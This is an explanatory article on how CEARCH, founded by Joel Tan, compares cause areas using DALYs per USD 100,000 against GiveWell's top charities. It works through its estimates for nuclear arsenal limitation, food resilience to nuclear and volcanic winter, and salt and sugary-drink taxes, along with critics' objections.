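# How Joel Tan and CEARCH compare catastrophic risks with global health

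## How CEARCH puts different causes on one scale

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) is a research and grantmaking organisation that estimates how much good an extra donation would do in causes as different as nuclear war, asteroid impact and high blood pressure. Joel Tan, a former civil servant in Singapore and later a consultant in political, economic and policy research, founded it in 2022. CEARCH is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar they give. It reports its estimate for each cause as a multiple of the good the same donation would do at one of the charities most highly recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator.

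CEARCH is small. Tan started with a seed grant of USD 100,000, and the team later had two people, according to *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*, a page by Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator that trained him.

### The founding complaint

In *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)*, Tan (2022) counted three big causes in effective altruism: global health, animal welfare and the risk from artificial intelligence. He attributed their standing to "historical happenstance", citing the philosopher Peter Singer's strong support for animal rights and the Future of Humanity Institute's influence on the early movement in Oxford. He added that researchers, for lack of time, did not always search systematically for as many causes as possible (say, more than a thousand) and then evaluate them all. CEARCH would try to do this, and it hoped to find a "Cause X" (the movement's name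 for an undiscovered cause better than the known ones) every three years.

Two commenters disputed this history on the day Tan published it. One, calebp, pointed out that organisations had changed direction and that prominent members such as Toby Ord had moved from global health to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. People had been looking for Cause X from the start. Perhaps they had found nothing better because the existing causes are very good according to some worldview.

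Michael St Jules went further and explained why a thoughtful person would arrive at roughly these causes anyway. A donor who insists on randomised trials will choose GiveWell's charities. One who accepts weaker evidence but still wants feedback on results will choose policy work and research and development, or campaigns for farmed animals if animals count for much. A donor willing to stake nearly everything on a small change in the probability of extinction will choose catastrophic risks, especially AI.

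Tan agreed that people had done a lot of research, but he worried that they had used different methods, so that a donor learns less from a thousand causes evaluated by a thousand people than from a thousand evaluated by one organisation. This argument is better than the one about accident, and neither reply refutes it. The wider record is mixed. *Strategic Cause Selection*, a page by Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes investigations of hundreds of possible causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. But *Doing Prioritization Better*, a later review of the movement's research, found that almost all of it ranks options within a cause rather than comparing causes with each other.

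Tan himself doubted that one small organisation could carry out the search. He had hoped to screen a cause in a day but found that he needed a week. A reader, David Mears, calculated that screening a thousand causes a year at that rate would take 20 researchers. CEARCH later compiled a longlist of 650 causes and, according to Charity Entrepreneurship, has researched around 20 of them. It singled out salt policy, taxes on sugary drinks and food supplies for a nuclear or volcanic winter. These ideas fit well into the second and third of St Jules's categories.

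### The unit and the benchmark

To compare interventions as different as an arms treaty and a malaria net, CEARCH scores each by the number of disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) it averts. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. A death counts as the number of years that a person of that age could still have expected to live (Campbell, 2025). An illness or injury counts as the number of years a person lives with it, multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 therefore equal two DALYs.

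CEARCH uses GiveWell's top charities as its yardstick because, Tan explained, most of the money it moves comes from effective altruists who would otherwise give to GiveWell. Redirecting such a donation does good only if the new recipient achieves more with it than those charities would. They are hard to beat. GiveWell (2026) lists their programmes as seasonal malaria medicine, insecticide-treated nets, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for infant vaccination. CEARCH also advises more traditional Asian donors, according to AVPN, a network of funders in Asia. The reasoning is weaker for these donors because their money may never have been going to GiveWell.

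CEARCH converted the benchmark into DALYs itself. GiveWell has considered DALYs, but it compares outcomes using its own moral weights. Its staff once set these collectively, and later versions drew on surveys. GiveWell's published multiples compare programmes with cash transfers to people in poverty, a lower bar than the GiveWell top charities that CEARCH uses, so "10x" in a GiveWell document means much lower cost-effectiveness than "10x" in a CEARCH one.

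### The formula

CEARCH's headline measure is marginal expected value (MEV), the expected DALYs averted by an additional USD 100,000. Tan defines it as

MEV = t × Σ(p × m × s × c)

where

- p is the probability that a given benefit or cost occurs;
- m is its moral weight, in DALYs per person affected;
- s is its scale, the number of people affected at any one time;
- c is its persistence, which CEARCH states as a number of baseline years after discounts;
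- t is tractability, the proportion of the problem that the additional money solves.

CEARCH adds up every benefit and subtracts every harm, such as the extra conventional wars that might follow if nuclear deterrence weakened.

As an invented example, suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people, and the benefit of preventing it lasts for the equivalent of 20 baseline years. CEARCH counts 29.3 DALYs per death, so the amount at stake is 0.01 × 29.3 × 1,000,000 × 20, or 5.86 million DALYs. If USD 100,000 of advocacy solves 0.02% of the problem, the MEV is 1,172 DALYs.

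Effective altruists usually compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and Tan presents his formula as an extension of that framework. Importance is p × m × s × c, and tractability is t. Neglectedness is captured partly by c (persistence), because a problem that others are already solving would not have lasted long anyway, and partly by t, because returns diminish as more money arrives. Persistence also covers problems that shrink without anybody working on them, as when economic growth improves sanitation and disease falls.

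Because the terms are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any term that applies throughout produces a tenfold error in the result. Tan thinks the difficulty for nuclear work is in estimating t. In a comment on his *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)*, from early 2023, he noted that it is hard to know an advocacy campaign's chances beforehand and about as hard to attribute success to it afterwards.

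### Deaths, injuries and income

The moral weight m lets CEARCH add different kinds of benefits together. CEARCH values averting one death at 29.3 DALYs. It starts from a full healthy life expectancy of 63.69 years and assumes that the person saved is of median age, halfway to the average age of death, which leaves just under 32 years. A minor age-based discount and an adjustment for the distribution of ages reduce this to 29.3.

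CEARCH counts a typical permanent injury as 6 DALYs, about a fifth as much as a death. It calculates this from the average disability weight for all injuries and the same assumptions about age.

Income is harder to convert into DALYs. CEARCH counts doubling one person's consumption for one year as 0.21 DALYs, so roughly 140 such doublings equal one death averted. Tan took the exchange rate between consumption and life from a GiveWell-funded survey by the research firm IDinsight and corrected it for social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. He suspected that even the corrected figure undervalues life, because many respondents said things like "life is priceless". If he is right, 0.21 is too high and CEARCH gives economic benefits too much credit. The effect on CEARCH's estimates would be limited, because in Tan's experience health effects tend to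 far outweigh the others. In the arsenal report, they make up about 81% of the burden.

CEARCH's published scale omits animal welfare, one of the three causes that Tan attributed to accident. The forum contributor Vasco Grilo raised this in a comment on *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, a 2024 CEARCH report by Tan's colleague Stan Pinsent. Grilo found no animal-welfare causes in CEARCH's longlist of 588, although the list included sporting excellence. Pinsent replied that CEARCH has nothing against such work in principle, but that comparisons between human and animal welfare are still too shaky. Tan has made some of these comparisons privately but, reasonably, prefers not to publish them because they depend so much on subjective judgement.

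### What a top charity is worth

Dividing each published MEV by its multiple gives the benchmark. For arsenal limitation, the headline MEV is 3,341,695 DALYs per USD 100,000, "around 5000x" a top charity. Grilo later used the unrounded multiple, 5,247. For food resilience, he used a multiple of 32.9 and a benchmark of 0.00737 DALYs per dollar for a top charity, or 737 per USD 100,000.

| Estimate | DALYs per USD 100,000 | GiveWell multiple | Implied benchmark |
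|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing nuclear weapons (2022) | 248 | 0.39x | 636 |
| Fungal disease vaccines (2022) | 1,104 | 1.7x | 649 |
| Asteroid defence (2022) | 1,352 | 2.1x | 644 |
| Nuclear arsenal limitation (2023) | 3,341,695 | 5,247x | 637 |
| Pilot study of a resilient food | 10,000 | 14x | 714 |
| Food-resilience advocacy (2024) | about 24,200 | 32.9x | 737 |

The first four rows all fit a benchmark near 637, allowing for rounding. The pilot study comes from CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pinsent's earlier work on the same cause. Its multiple of 14x fits a benchmark of 737, whereas 637 would have given about 16x, so CEARCH had probably raised the benchmark by then.

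Both 637 and 737 DALYs per USD 100,000 are plausible values. At 29.3 DALYs per death, they equal about USD 4,600 and USD 4,000 per life saved, respectively. GiveWell estimates USD 3,500 per life saved for one supplement programme. The match is only rough because such programmes save young children, who lose more than 29.3 healthy years when they die.

Raising the benchmark from 637 to 737 cuts every multiple by about 14%, even when the estimates for the causes themselves don't change. Arsenal limitation would fall from 5,247x to about 4,530x, and food-resilience advocacy would have scored 38x on the old benchmark. The order of causes by DALYs stays the same, but multiples from different years are not strictly comparable, and a cause near a cut-off can move from one side to the other. For example, 7,000 DALYs per USD 100,000 is 11x on the old benchmark and 9.5x on the new one. This doesn't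 matter when causes differ a hundredfold, but the DALY figures are the safer guide when choosing between two causes at around 30x.

### Three rounds and a bar of ten

CEARCH researches a cause in up to three rounds. A shallow report takes one week of desktop research. If the estimate is at least 10x, the cause gets an intermediate report, which involves two weeks of desktop research and expert interviews. If the estimate is still at least 10x, CEARCH produces a deep report, which takes four weeks and involves more interviews and possibly commissioned surveys and quantitative modelling. These times are approximate, and Pinsent's intermediate report took three weeks.

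The bar is high because early estimates tend to overstate a cause's value. One reason is the optimizer's curse. Every estimate contains some random error, and the causes that rank highest do so partly because they are good and partly because the error happened to favour them. If a hundred causes were equally good, rough estimates would still rank one first, and closer study would bring its estimate back down to the level of the rest.

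The other reason is that models gain steps as researchers spend more time on them. A one-week model might go straight from advocates persuading a government to lives being saved. With more time, a researcher notices that the government must also pass the measure, fund it and enforce it, and each added step multiplies the estimate by a probability below one. More research also turns up side benefits, but Tan expects these to add less than the extra steps take away. Grilo, who reviewed drafts of the food-resilience estimate, reported that it shrank to around a tenth of its earlier size during his review, as Tan would predict, and he expected it to shrink further.

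For health causes, 10x is also the bar for recommending a cause to donors. It has to allow for GiveWell discounting its own estimates more strictly than CEARCH has time to do. Tan guesses that the difference is perhaps a factor of three. He therefore does not want anyone to take 10x literally, and describes it as a reasonably confident claim that a cause probably beats GiveWell's charities by some margin.

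A bar like this does not guard against estimates that are too low. None of CEARCH's first three causes passed it. Tan had expected fungal disease to score best, followed by nuclear war and then asteroids. Instead, asteroids scored best and nuclear war worst, which he took as a small piece of evidence against choosing causes by intuition. But a shallow report tests only one intervention, the one that looks most effective after a brief survey of the options. A few months later, Tan modelled limits on nuclear arsenals instead of abolition, and the score for nuclear war rose from 0.39x to about 5,000x.

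## Estimating the value of work on nuclear war and nuclear winter

The jump from 0.39x to about 5,000x came from tractability. In his *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)*, Tan estimated the value of persuading the United States, Russia and China to keep no more than 350 nuclear warheads each, about as many as China then had. The estimated value per dollar was about 13,000 times higher than for lobbying for abolition, even though Tan had meanwhile cut his estimate of the harm at stake roughly tenfold. This implies that he thought a dollar spent on limitation solves something like 100,000 times more of the problem. His reason was that Moscow has signed many treaties limiting its arsenal, while countries have given up nuclear weapons altogether only in circumstances that nobody can recreate, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the end of apartheid.

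### The harm at stake

Tan considered three wars: NATO against Russia, the US against China, and India against Pakistan. He averaged published estimates of each war's death toll, then weighted the wars by their likelihood. The weighted average is 3.22 billion deaths. Of these, 99.5 million people die violently and 3.12 billion (97%) starve afterwards, because smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail.

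He put the probability of such a war at 0.6% a year. The benefit of removing the risk lasts for the equivalent of 52 baseline years, mainly because he expected a 2% chance each year that the treaty would collapse. The calculation for deaths then runs:

- 3.22 billion deaths × 29.3 DALYs = about 94 billion DALYs per war;
- × 52 baseline years = about 4.9 trillion DALYs;
- × 0.6% (0.64% before rounding) = about 31 billion DALYs.

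Injuries add 0.2 billion and lost income 7.35 billion, which brings the total to 3.88 × 10^10, or 38.8 billion DALYs.

Tan also subtracted the harm from conventional wars that nuclear weapons now deter. He assumed that such a war kills 311,000 people, the average for conflicts of the past century. That is surely too low for a war between great powers, but even if each of these wars killed a thousand times as many people, the harm would still be less than 1% of the benefit.

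The famine figure matters much more. Tan treated mass starvation as the normal result of a nuclear war, whereas Pinsent, in a later report for CEARCH, put the chance of a large nuclear war causing a nuclear winter at 20%. Grilo estimates that Pinsent's inputs imply about 6% of humanity would starve on average after such a war. That is around 500 million people, a sixth of Tan's figure.

### What the campaign would achieve

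Tan estimated that the campaign had a 1.5% chance of success, and that success would cut the expected harm of nuclear war by 48%. He assumed that harm is proportional to the number of warheads, so a superpower war fought with 350 a side, instead of 1,000 or more, would do about a third of the damage. The harm from a war between India and Pakistan would not change. Assuming proportionality favors the campaign, because if each side aims at the largest cities first, the first 350 warheads would kill more people than the same number fired later.

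The plan also requires China to stop at 350. That was already a lot to ask in 2023, and it is harder to ask now that China "surges toward parity" with the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026).

Tan estimated the cost at about USD 17.6 million by averaging two figures. Ten years of spending by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons would come to USD 20.1 million, and ten staff in each of the three countries for ten years would come to USD 15 million. Tan chose ten years because the International Campaign took that long to get its ban treaty passed. But he also judged existing efforts at abolition ineffective, so ten years is a weak guide to how long it takes to change the policy of a nuclear power.

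These inputs do not produce the published result. A 1.5% chance of a 48% reduction solves 0.7% of the problem, and dividing by 176 (the number of times USD 100,000 goes into the budget) gives 0.00004 per USD 100,000. Tan's report gives 0.00009. This is not a typo in the report, because CEARCH's calculation sheet, *Marginal Expected Value of Lobbying for Arsenal Limitation to Mitigate Nuclear War*, has the same headline figure of 3,341,695 DALYs. That figure implies that the whole campaign solves 1.5% of the problem, which is the chance of success alone, so Tan seems to have left out the 48%. Including it reduces the estimate to about 1.6 million DALYs averted per USD 100,000 and the multiple to about 2,500x.

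### Two ways to take an average

A factor of two makes little difference to an estimate this high. The 1.5% chance of success is a much bigger problem, because Tan got it by averaging two figures that differ by a factor of about eight million.

For the first estimate, an "outside view", Tan looked at past negotiations over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and calculated the share of years in which governments signed a treaty. Giving most weight to the nuclear cases, he arrived at 17%. For the second, an "inside view", he guessed the chance of persuading each country if the other two also agreed: 0.7% for the United States, 0.3% for China and 0.1% for Russia. Multiplying these gives 0.0000021%.

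Tan trusted the pessimistic figure more and gave it ten elevenths of the weight, which produces an estimate of 1.5%. But the pessimistic figure is so small that it adds almost nothing to an arithmetic average, and the result is about one eleventh of 17%. Making the pessimistic figure even smaller would barely change the estimate.

David Denkenberger, co-founder and research director of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), pointed this out within a week. He argued that the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is more appropriate when numbers differ so widely. For example, the geometric mean of 1% and 0.01% is 0.1%. Tan's two figures give 0.006% with equal weights and about 0.00001% with Tan's own weights. Denkenberger thought the second result would make the campaign significantly worse than GiveWell's charities. A year later, Grilo did the calculation and got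 3.12% of the value of a top charity.

| Chance that all three countries agree | Multiple by Tan's method | Multiple with the 48% included |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (arithmetic mean, Tan's weights) | 5,247x | about 2,500x |
| 0.1% (Russia's figure alone) | about 350x | about 170x |
| 0.006% (geometric mean, equal weights) | about 21x | about 10x |
| 0.000009% (geometric mean, Tan's weights) | 0.03x | 0.015x |

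The right average depends on what the two figures represent. If there is a one-in-eleven chance that campaigns like this succeed 17% of the time, and a ten-in-eleven chance that they are hopeless, then 1.5% is the correct probability of success. But if the figures are two rough measurements of the same thing, and differ because at least one method is bad, the geometric mean is a better compromise. Tan came round to this view in March 2024, and now prefers geometric means when estimates differ in method and arithmetic means when they capture a real difference, as when an intervention affects people differently.

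Both inputs are poor, though, so even a better average of them would be unreliable. Tan himself explained that the 17% is flawed because governments tend to negotiate when a treaty already looks possible, and because in all his cases they began the talks themselves, whereas a charity would first have to persuade them. Even a one-in-eleven chance that the 17% is right seems too high.

The pessimistic figure has the opposite fault, because multiplying the three percentages treats the three countries' willingness as unrelated. Denkenberger noted that agreement becomes likelier if they are correlated, which they surely are, since a thaw that made the United States willing would probably affect Russia too. If the three always moved together, the chance of a deal would be 0.1%, the figure for Russia, the least willing country. This is almost 50,000 times higher than Tan's product, and this change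 alone would give about 170x. Grilo's 0.03x also implies that limitation is no more promising than abolition, after adjusting for Tan's lower estimate of the harm at stake. That is hard to believe, because limitation requires three countries to keep 350 warheads, while abolition requires every nuclear power to keep none.

The same problem affects the 0.6% probability of war. Tan averaged five estimates, which ranged from 0.00003% in his own calculation to 2.21% in an expert survey. With the weights he describes, a geometric mean would be about 0.03%, a twentieth of his figure. But his own calculation starts from the chance of war between two countries picked at random, which is a poor model of NATO and Russia, so the geometric mean is probably too low here.

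Tan described his result as robust because tractability could fall a thousandfold and still leave limitation comfortably ahead of GiveWell. Such a fall would reduce 5,247x to about 5x, or 2.5x with the missing 48%, which is still ahead of GiveWell but below CEARCH's own bar of 10x. The change of average alone lowers the chance of success by a factor of about 170,000, so a donor cannot use the model to determine whether this campaign is more cost-effective than a malaria charity.

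Tan seems to have reached much the same conclusion. In March 2024 he called the report "definitely superseded/out-of-date". In May 2025 he said that CEARCH had deprioritised the cause about two years earlier, which would be within months of the report's publication. He could not remember the precise reason, but thought it had to do with tractability and how much small changes in method moved the estimate. He now considered food policy for a nuclear or volcanic winter more promising.

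### Feeding people through a nuclear winter

If nearly everyone who dies in a nuclear war dies of hunger, one can try to prevent the hunger instead of the war. In 2023, Tan accepted that enough emergency food could in principle prevent all the starvation, but he set the option aside because he thought changing the world's food supply would cost orders of magnitude more than lobbying. Denkenberger replied that nobody has to change the food system in advance, and that a few hundred million dollars for research, development and planning would help considerably. He estimated the cost at between USD 0.20 and USD 400 per life saved.

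Pinsent took up the question in the intermediate report for CEARCH. He studied "resilient" foods, which people can produce when ordinary farming fails: seaweed, crops from mass-produced greenhouses, or sugar made from inedible plant matter. The technology exists, but nobody had run a pilot study to find out what would prevent a rapid increase in production. Pinsent estimated that one pilot would cost USD 23 million and reduce famine deaths by 0.66% if the catastrophe came, saving about 16 million people. His simplified calculation, per USD 100,000, is

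98 billion DALYs × 0.87 × 0.00025 × 0.0066 × 17 ÷ 230 = about 10,400 DALYs

where 0.87 is the share of the harm left after the years needed to do the study, 0.00025 is the annual probability of the catastrophe, 17 is persistence in baseline years, and 230 is the cost in units of USD 100,000. This agrees with the published 10,000 DALYs, or 14x.

Pinsent then ran the model 3,000 times, varying each input over a range. The pilot did worse than a GiveWell top charity in 53% of the runs and at least ten times better in 18%, so the average of 14x depends on a minority of very good outcomes. A donor who cares only about expected value can accept those odds. But the good outcomes depend on the ranges, most of which Pinsent chose by judgement.

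Averaging caused a dispute here too. Pinsent's 20% chance of nuclear winter after a large war combined three estimates: 60%, 9% and 0.04%. Grilo preferred a version of the geometric mean that gives 3.6%, which would cut the multiple to 2.5x. Pinsent replied that CEARCH had already made the geometric mean its default, but that it would be "unjustifiably confident" to conclude from only three estimates, two of them CEARCH's own, that the probability was 2% (the plain geometric mean gives about 3%). Their estimates of total famine deaths were closer. Grilo expected 4.4% of humanity to starve after a large nuclear war, against Pinsent's 6.2%, because he thought nuclear winter was less likely but famine without it was more likely. Scaled by those figures, the pilot would still score about 10x.

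### From new foods to food policy

In the deep report, which CEARCH summarised in July 2024, Pinsent changed his view of the main threat and his recommended response. He had earlier attributed over 95% of the danger to nuclear war. A commenter researching food losses from eruptions objected that his eruption rates came from an outdated source and that eruptions below the very largest size can cool the planet by two or three degrees for years. In the deep report, Pinsent counted milder events and found volcanoes to be the main source of risk. He put the chance of at least 1°C of cooling over land at about 1 in 400 each year.

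Most of the expected harm comes from cooling of 1 to 4°C. The world could then still grow enough food for everyone if countries redirected animal feed to people, wasted less and kept trading. The danger is that they ban exports. For the mildest events (up to 2.65°C), Pinsent assumed an 80% chance that nobody starves, an 18% chance that trade stops and 3% of humanity dies, and a 2% chance that countries also fail to adapt and 6% dies. As a result, Grilo calculated, resilient foods account for less than 1% of the deaths averted by a policy breakthrough in Pinsent's model.

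Pinsent recommended paying advocates to get governments to plan for such a shortage. Seven experts gave a two-person, five-year campaign costing about USD 1 million an average chance of roughly 24% of achieving a significant breakthrough in one country. A breakthrough would cut the global harm from cooling events by about 0.35%. The expected harm is 11.3 million DALYs a year, and the benefit lasts for 25 baseline years:

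11.3 million × 25 × 24.2% × 0.353% ÷ 10 = about 24,100 DALYs per USD 100,000

This matches the published figure of 24,000 DALYs, "around 30x" a top charity. The campaign averts an expected 6,000 deaths, at about USD 170 each. Unlike the arsenal estimate, this one does not depend on rival powers agreeing with each other. Pinsent had also looked at changing World Trade Organization rules that might discourage countries from storing food, but a person with long experience at the WTO told him that the rules restrict very little stockpiling and that reform had made no progress.

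Tan saw two ways the work could do harm. A country that expects to survive a nuclear winter may be less afraid to use nuclear weapons, and its rivals may mistake its preparations for preparations for war. Both risks are smaller if advocates talk about food security in general, as some of the experts advised anyway.

### ALLFED's objections

ALLFED welcomed the report but thought it understated the nuclear threat. Pinsent had put the chance of a war with at least 100 detonations involving the US, Russia or China at 0.10% a year, while some peer-reviewed estimates are as high as 1%. ALLFED also wanted him to give more weight to the forecasting site Metaculus, which estimated 0.30%. Pinsent answered that the Metaculus figure covers any war of that size, including one between India and Pakistan, which most of his experts considered a main risk. Grilo added that the 1% refers to launching a nuclear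 weapon, which need not lead to 100 detonations. These are good answers, and they make the threefold gap between Pinsent's estimate and Metaculus's look reasonable.

ALLFED next argued that a war between the large powers would probably involve most of their deployed weapons, since each side would fire its land-based missiles before losing them. Pinsent reran his model with at least 1,000 detonations. Cooling at the 75th percentile (which a quarter of outcomes exceed) rose from 0.66°C to 1.24°C. A more pessimistic assumption about how much soot burning cities produce raised it to 3°C. The physics of soot is therefore a bigger source of uncertainty than the number of warheads, and more expertise on nuclear strategy would not resolve the uncertainty about soot.

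ALLFED's third objection, about what to fund, was that Pinsent had treated research as if it meant only pilot studies, when his own report relied on years of basic work on diets, yields and trade, much of it ALLFED's. It added that a 1% fall in food output raises prices by about 7%, so being able to produce 19% more food at short notice could save millions of lives even in a smaller crisis. Pinsent conceded that he was perhaps "guilty of taking its theoretical research for granted" and maintained only that the next dollar should go to advocacy. An ALLFED study, *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global*, gives some support to both sides. In its model of a nuclear winter, resilient foods prevent famine in many countries, but feeding everyone also requires trade to continue. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez and Denkenberger, 2025) likewise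 sets out an agenda for both research and policy.

### Would 30x survive further checks?

Grilo accepted much of Pinsent's reasoning but cut the result from 32.9x to about 4x. He did it in three steps.

Grilo first tested the mortality figures against the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815, which cooled the land by about 1°C. He extrapolated from Pinsent's assumptions that 2.6% of humanity, or 27 million people, would have died. Historians' estimates reach about 117,000 deaths in Indonesia, and one list of famines adds 65,000 in Europe. Even after allowing generously for unrecorded deaths, Grilo found that mortality in Europe was less than a tenth of what the model predicts. Correcting for this roughly halves the cost-effectiveness.

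Pinsent agreed that his model is very sensitive to these figures, but he doubted that 1815 is a fair test. Almost everyone then ate food grown nearby, so a collapse of trade, the main cause of death in his model, would have done them little harm. He also thought a famine that killed 1% of humanity across Asia and Africa might have left no record. The point about trade is convincing, but it also removes the best historical check on the model. Without that check, the model relies on Pinsent's judgement that there is a one-in-five chance that trade breaks down.

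Grilo's second correction, for persistence, lowers the estimate by another quarter. He expected the world to become less vulnerable to famine faster than Pinsent expected, because extreme poverty and malnutrition are falling quickly. Pinsent replied that richer populations depend more on traded food, and that a subsistence farmer in a warm country may survive a bad year better than a middle-class family in a city.

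The last correction, a cut to one third, is the largest and the least supported. Grilo guessed that the estimate would keep shrinking as it had during his review, and he suspected that experts overrate work in their own field. Pinsent agreed about the experts, but only two of his seven experts worked on food resilience, and they were only slightly more optimistic than the rest. Grilo also worried that a grant for advocacy might free an organisation's other money for research that Pinsent considered less effective. Pinsent had mentioned this risk but left it out of his figures. Without the last cut, Grilo's corrections leave food policy at about 12x, just above CEARCH's bar.

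## Estimating the value of health policy and choosing what to fund

CEARCH's health estimates have the same structure as Pinsent's estimate for food policy. In both, a donor pays a few advocates, who have a modest chance of getting a government to do what they ask. Unlike Pinsent's estimate, the health estimates don't require a guess about how likely a disaster is. High blood pressure (hypertension) caused 231 million DALYs worldwide in 2024, according to the updated summary of Tan's *Deep Report on Hypertension* (2023), and the burden is growing as countries get richer and people eat worse and exercise less. Only 4% of countries have the salt policies that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends, and Tan estimates a 1% chance that a given country introduces them in a given year.

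A law is also cheap for the donor, because it covers everyone in the country and the government pays to implement it. Drugs, however, do far more for each patient. A commenter, leapie, pointed out that a blood-pressure drug costing USD 3.75 a month in the United States lowers pressure three or four times as much as eating less salt. But someone has to pay for the drugs every month, and CEARCH argues that in poor countries charities would have to pay permanently, as they do for malaria nets.

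### How 300x became 30x

In *Shallow Report on Hypertension* (2022), Tan considered lobbying one government for a tax on sodium, the harmful part of salt. The tax would be about USD 0.23 per gram above recommended levels, and fresh fruit, vegetables, meat and dairy would be exempt. He put 12.8 billion DALYs at stake worldwide, 84% of them from ill health and the rest from lost income. This equals about 44 years of the current burden. The calculation then runs:

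- 67 mg less sodium per person per day × 0.046% less hypertension per milligram = 3.1% less hypertension in that country;
- × 13% chance that the campaign succeeds = 0.4%;
- ÷ 193 countries = 0.0021% of the world's burden;
- × 12.8 billion DALYs = about 267,000 DALYs;
- ÷ 1.37, because the campaign costs USD 137,000 = about 195,000 DALYs per USD 100,000.

Allowing for rounding, this is the published figure of 190,927 DALYs, or 300x a GiveWell top charity.

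The most surprising input is the cost. Advocacy accounts for USD 123,000 of it, enough for a very small team for one year. Running the tax would cost the government about USD 0.93 per person. In a country of average size (about 41 million people), that is USD 38 million, or USD 5 million after allowing for the 87% chance that the tax never passes. Tan entered this as USD 14,000 because he reasoned that a government dollar does far less good than a dollar given to GiveWell's charities, since governments usually spend less effectively and on much richer people. But a discount of more than 300-fold is very large for a poor country, where the money might otherwise pay for clinics. Counting the government's money in full would cut the estimate from 300x to about 8x.

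Tan warned that the estimate might fall by one or two orders of magnitude. On the day he published it, a commenter called bruce questioned whether two people could win or lose such a campaign in a year. He also asked what would happen if the campaign only brought forward a tax that was coming anyway. If it gained five years, about 1.2 billion DALYs would be at stake, a tenth of Tan's figure. CEARCH accepted both points in its intermediate report. It allowed three years per campaign, which it called possibly the biggest reason for the fall to 80x, and it lowered the estimate to account for policies that governments already had or would later adopt.

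| | Shallow | Intermediate | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Sodium tax | Tax and four others | Tax and four others |
| Chance of success | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Fall in sodium if all pass (mg per day) | 67 | 951 | 414 |
| DALYs per USD 100,000 | 190,927 | 49,419 | 23,168 |
| GiveWell multiple | 300x | 80x | 30x |

The four additional policies are compulsory limits on salt in processed food, healthier menus in places such as schools and hospitals, public education, and warning labels on the front of packets. The limits have the largest effect, accounting for 226 of the 414 mg in the deep report. Tan also thinks the limits are easier to pass than a tax.

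Adding policies should have raised the estimate, but the link between salt and disease turned out to be much weaker than Tan had first assumed. In the shallow report, he estimated that eating 100 mg less sodium a day reduces hypertension by 4.6%, whereas his estimate in the deep report was a 0.1% reduction in the disease burden. The 4.6% figure came from a single trial in which people cut their sodium by about 820 mg, and Tan assumed that a cut of 67 mg would have a proportional effect. Another commenter, Marshall, had doubted that the effect on blood pressure is linear for such small changes. For the deep report, Tan commissioned a model from an epidemiologist.

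With the new figures, the whole package would remove about 0.4% of a country's burden. In an average country, this is worth about 750 DALYs a year after allowing for the 9% chance of success. If the benefit lasts for 44 baseline years and the campaign costs USD 137,000, as in the shallow report, the result is about 24,000 DALYs per USD 100,000, close to the published result. Paying advocates for three years instead of one would reduce this to roughly 9,000, or 12x. The published 30x therefore probably requires advocates to choose countries where they can do more good than average.

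When the funder Founders Pledge later asked CEARCH to evaluate two large charities working on salt, Tan estimated that about 10% of such campaigns succeed because of the charity. He had much better evidence for this estimate than for the nuclear campaign's chance of success, because many countries have considered taxes on unhealthy food and some have passed them.

### Taxing sugary drinks

Tan's estimate for type 2 diabetes has changed more. Lobbying for a tax on sugary drinks scored 1,000x (634,277 DALYs per USD 100,000) in Tan's *Shallow Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2* (2023) and 20x (11,036 DALYs) in CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2*. It then rose to about 50x, contrary to CEARCH's expectation that estimates fall with research. CEARCH's table of results lists 35,135 DALYs, while the summary of Tan's *Deep Report on Diabetes*, updated in August 2025, lists 40,422.

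The tax scores higher than salt policy because of adjustments Tan added to the basic figures. A 20% tax reduces consumption by 12%, and eliminating sugary drinks would reduce diabetes by 3%, so the tax prevents about 0.36% of diabetes. That is close to the 0.4% for salt, and both policies have a 9% chance of success, but diabetes causes only about a third as many DALYs as hypertension. In an earlier version, counting heart disease added 200% to the tax's benefit, and choosing the most promising countries added 600% to its cost-effectiveness. The difference between 50x for the tax and 30x for salt policy is therefore weak evidence that a donor should prefer the tax.

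Tan also estimated how much people lose when their favourite drink costs more. He surveyed 16 people, mainly through the Effective Altruism Forum, and at first concluded that each person would lose 0.001 DALYs a year under a complete ban. Commenters multiplied this by the world's population and got 8.1 million DALYs a year, against 3.5 million DALYs of diabetes prevented, so on those figures a ban would do more harm than good. Tan admitted a mistake in how he had deducted the loss and recalculated it, but replied that the commenters had left out the benefits for heart disease and income. He now deducts only 0.4% for the loss.

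That figure looks too low. In his recalculation, Tan assumed that a 20% price rise takes away only about 2% of people's freedom to buy sugary drinks, although it reduces the number they can afford by 17%. He then divided the loss by ten, apparently because people can switch to diet drinks. But the survey had already told people that they could still have those, as a commenter named Daniel pointed out. Using milder adjustments, Daniel found that the loss was several times larger than the gain. The survey had only sixteen volunteers, so it cannot settle the matter. This objection applies less to salt limits, for which Tan deducts 8%, because manufacturers can reduce salt gradually and people's taste adapts.

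### GiveWell's estimate for salt

In 2021, GiveWell judged in *Community Salt Substitution for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk* that replacing ordinary salt with a substitute containing potassium was not cost-effective enough to fund. It changed its mind after a trial in 600 Chinese villages, in which the substitute reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke by 13% among people at high risk.

GiveWell's *Dietary Salt Modification for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) describes a possible programme for 40 million people in China and India. It would cost USD 9.7 million over three years, or about 8 cents per person per year, and reduce cardiovascular deaths by about 3% for just over four years. GiveWell expects it to prevent 11,348 deaths, at USD 855 each, and rates it at 14 times the value of cash transfers to poor people.

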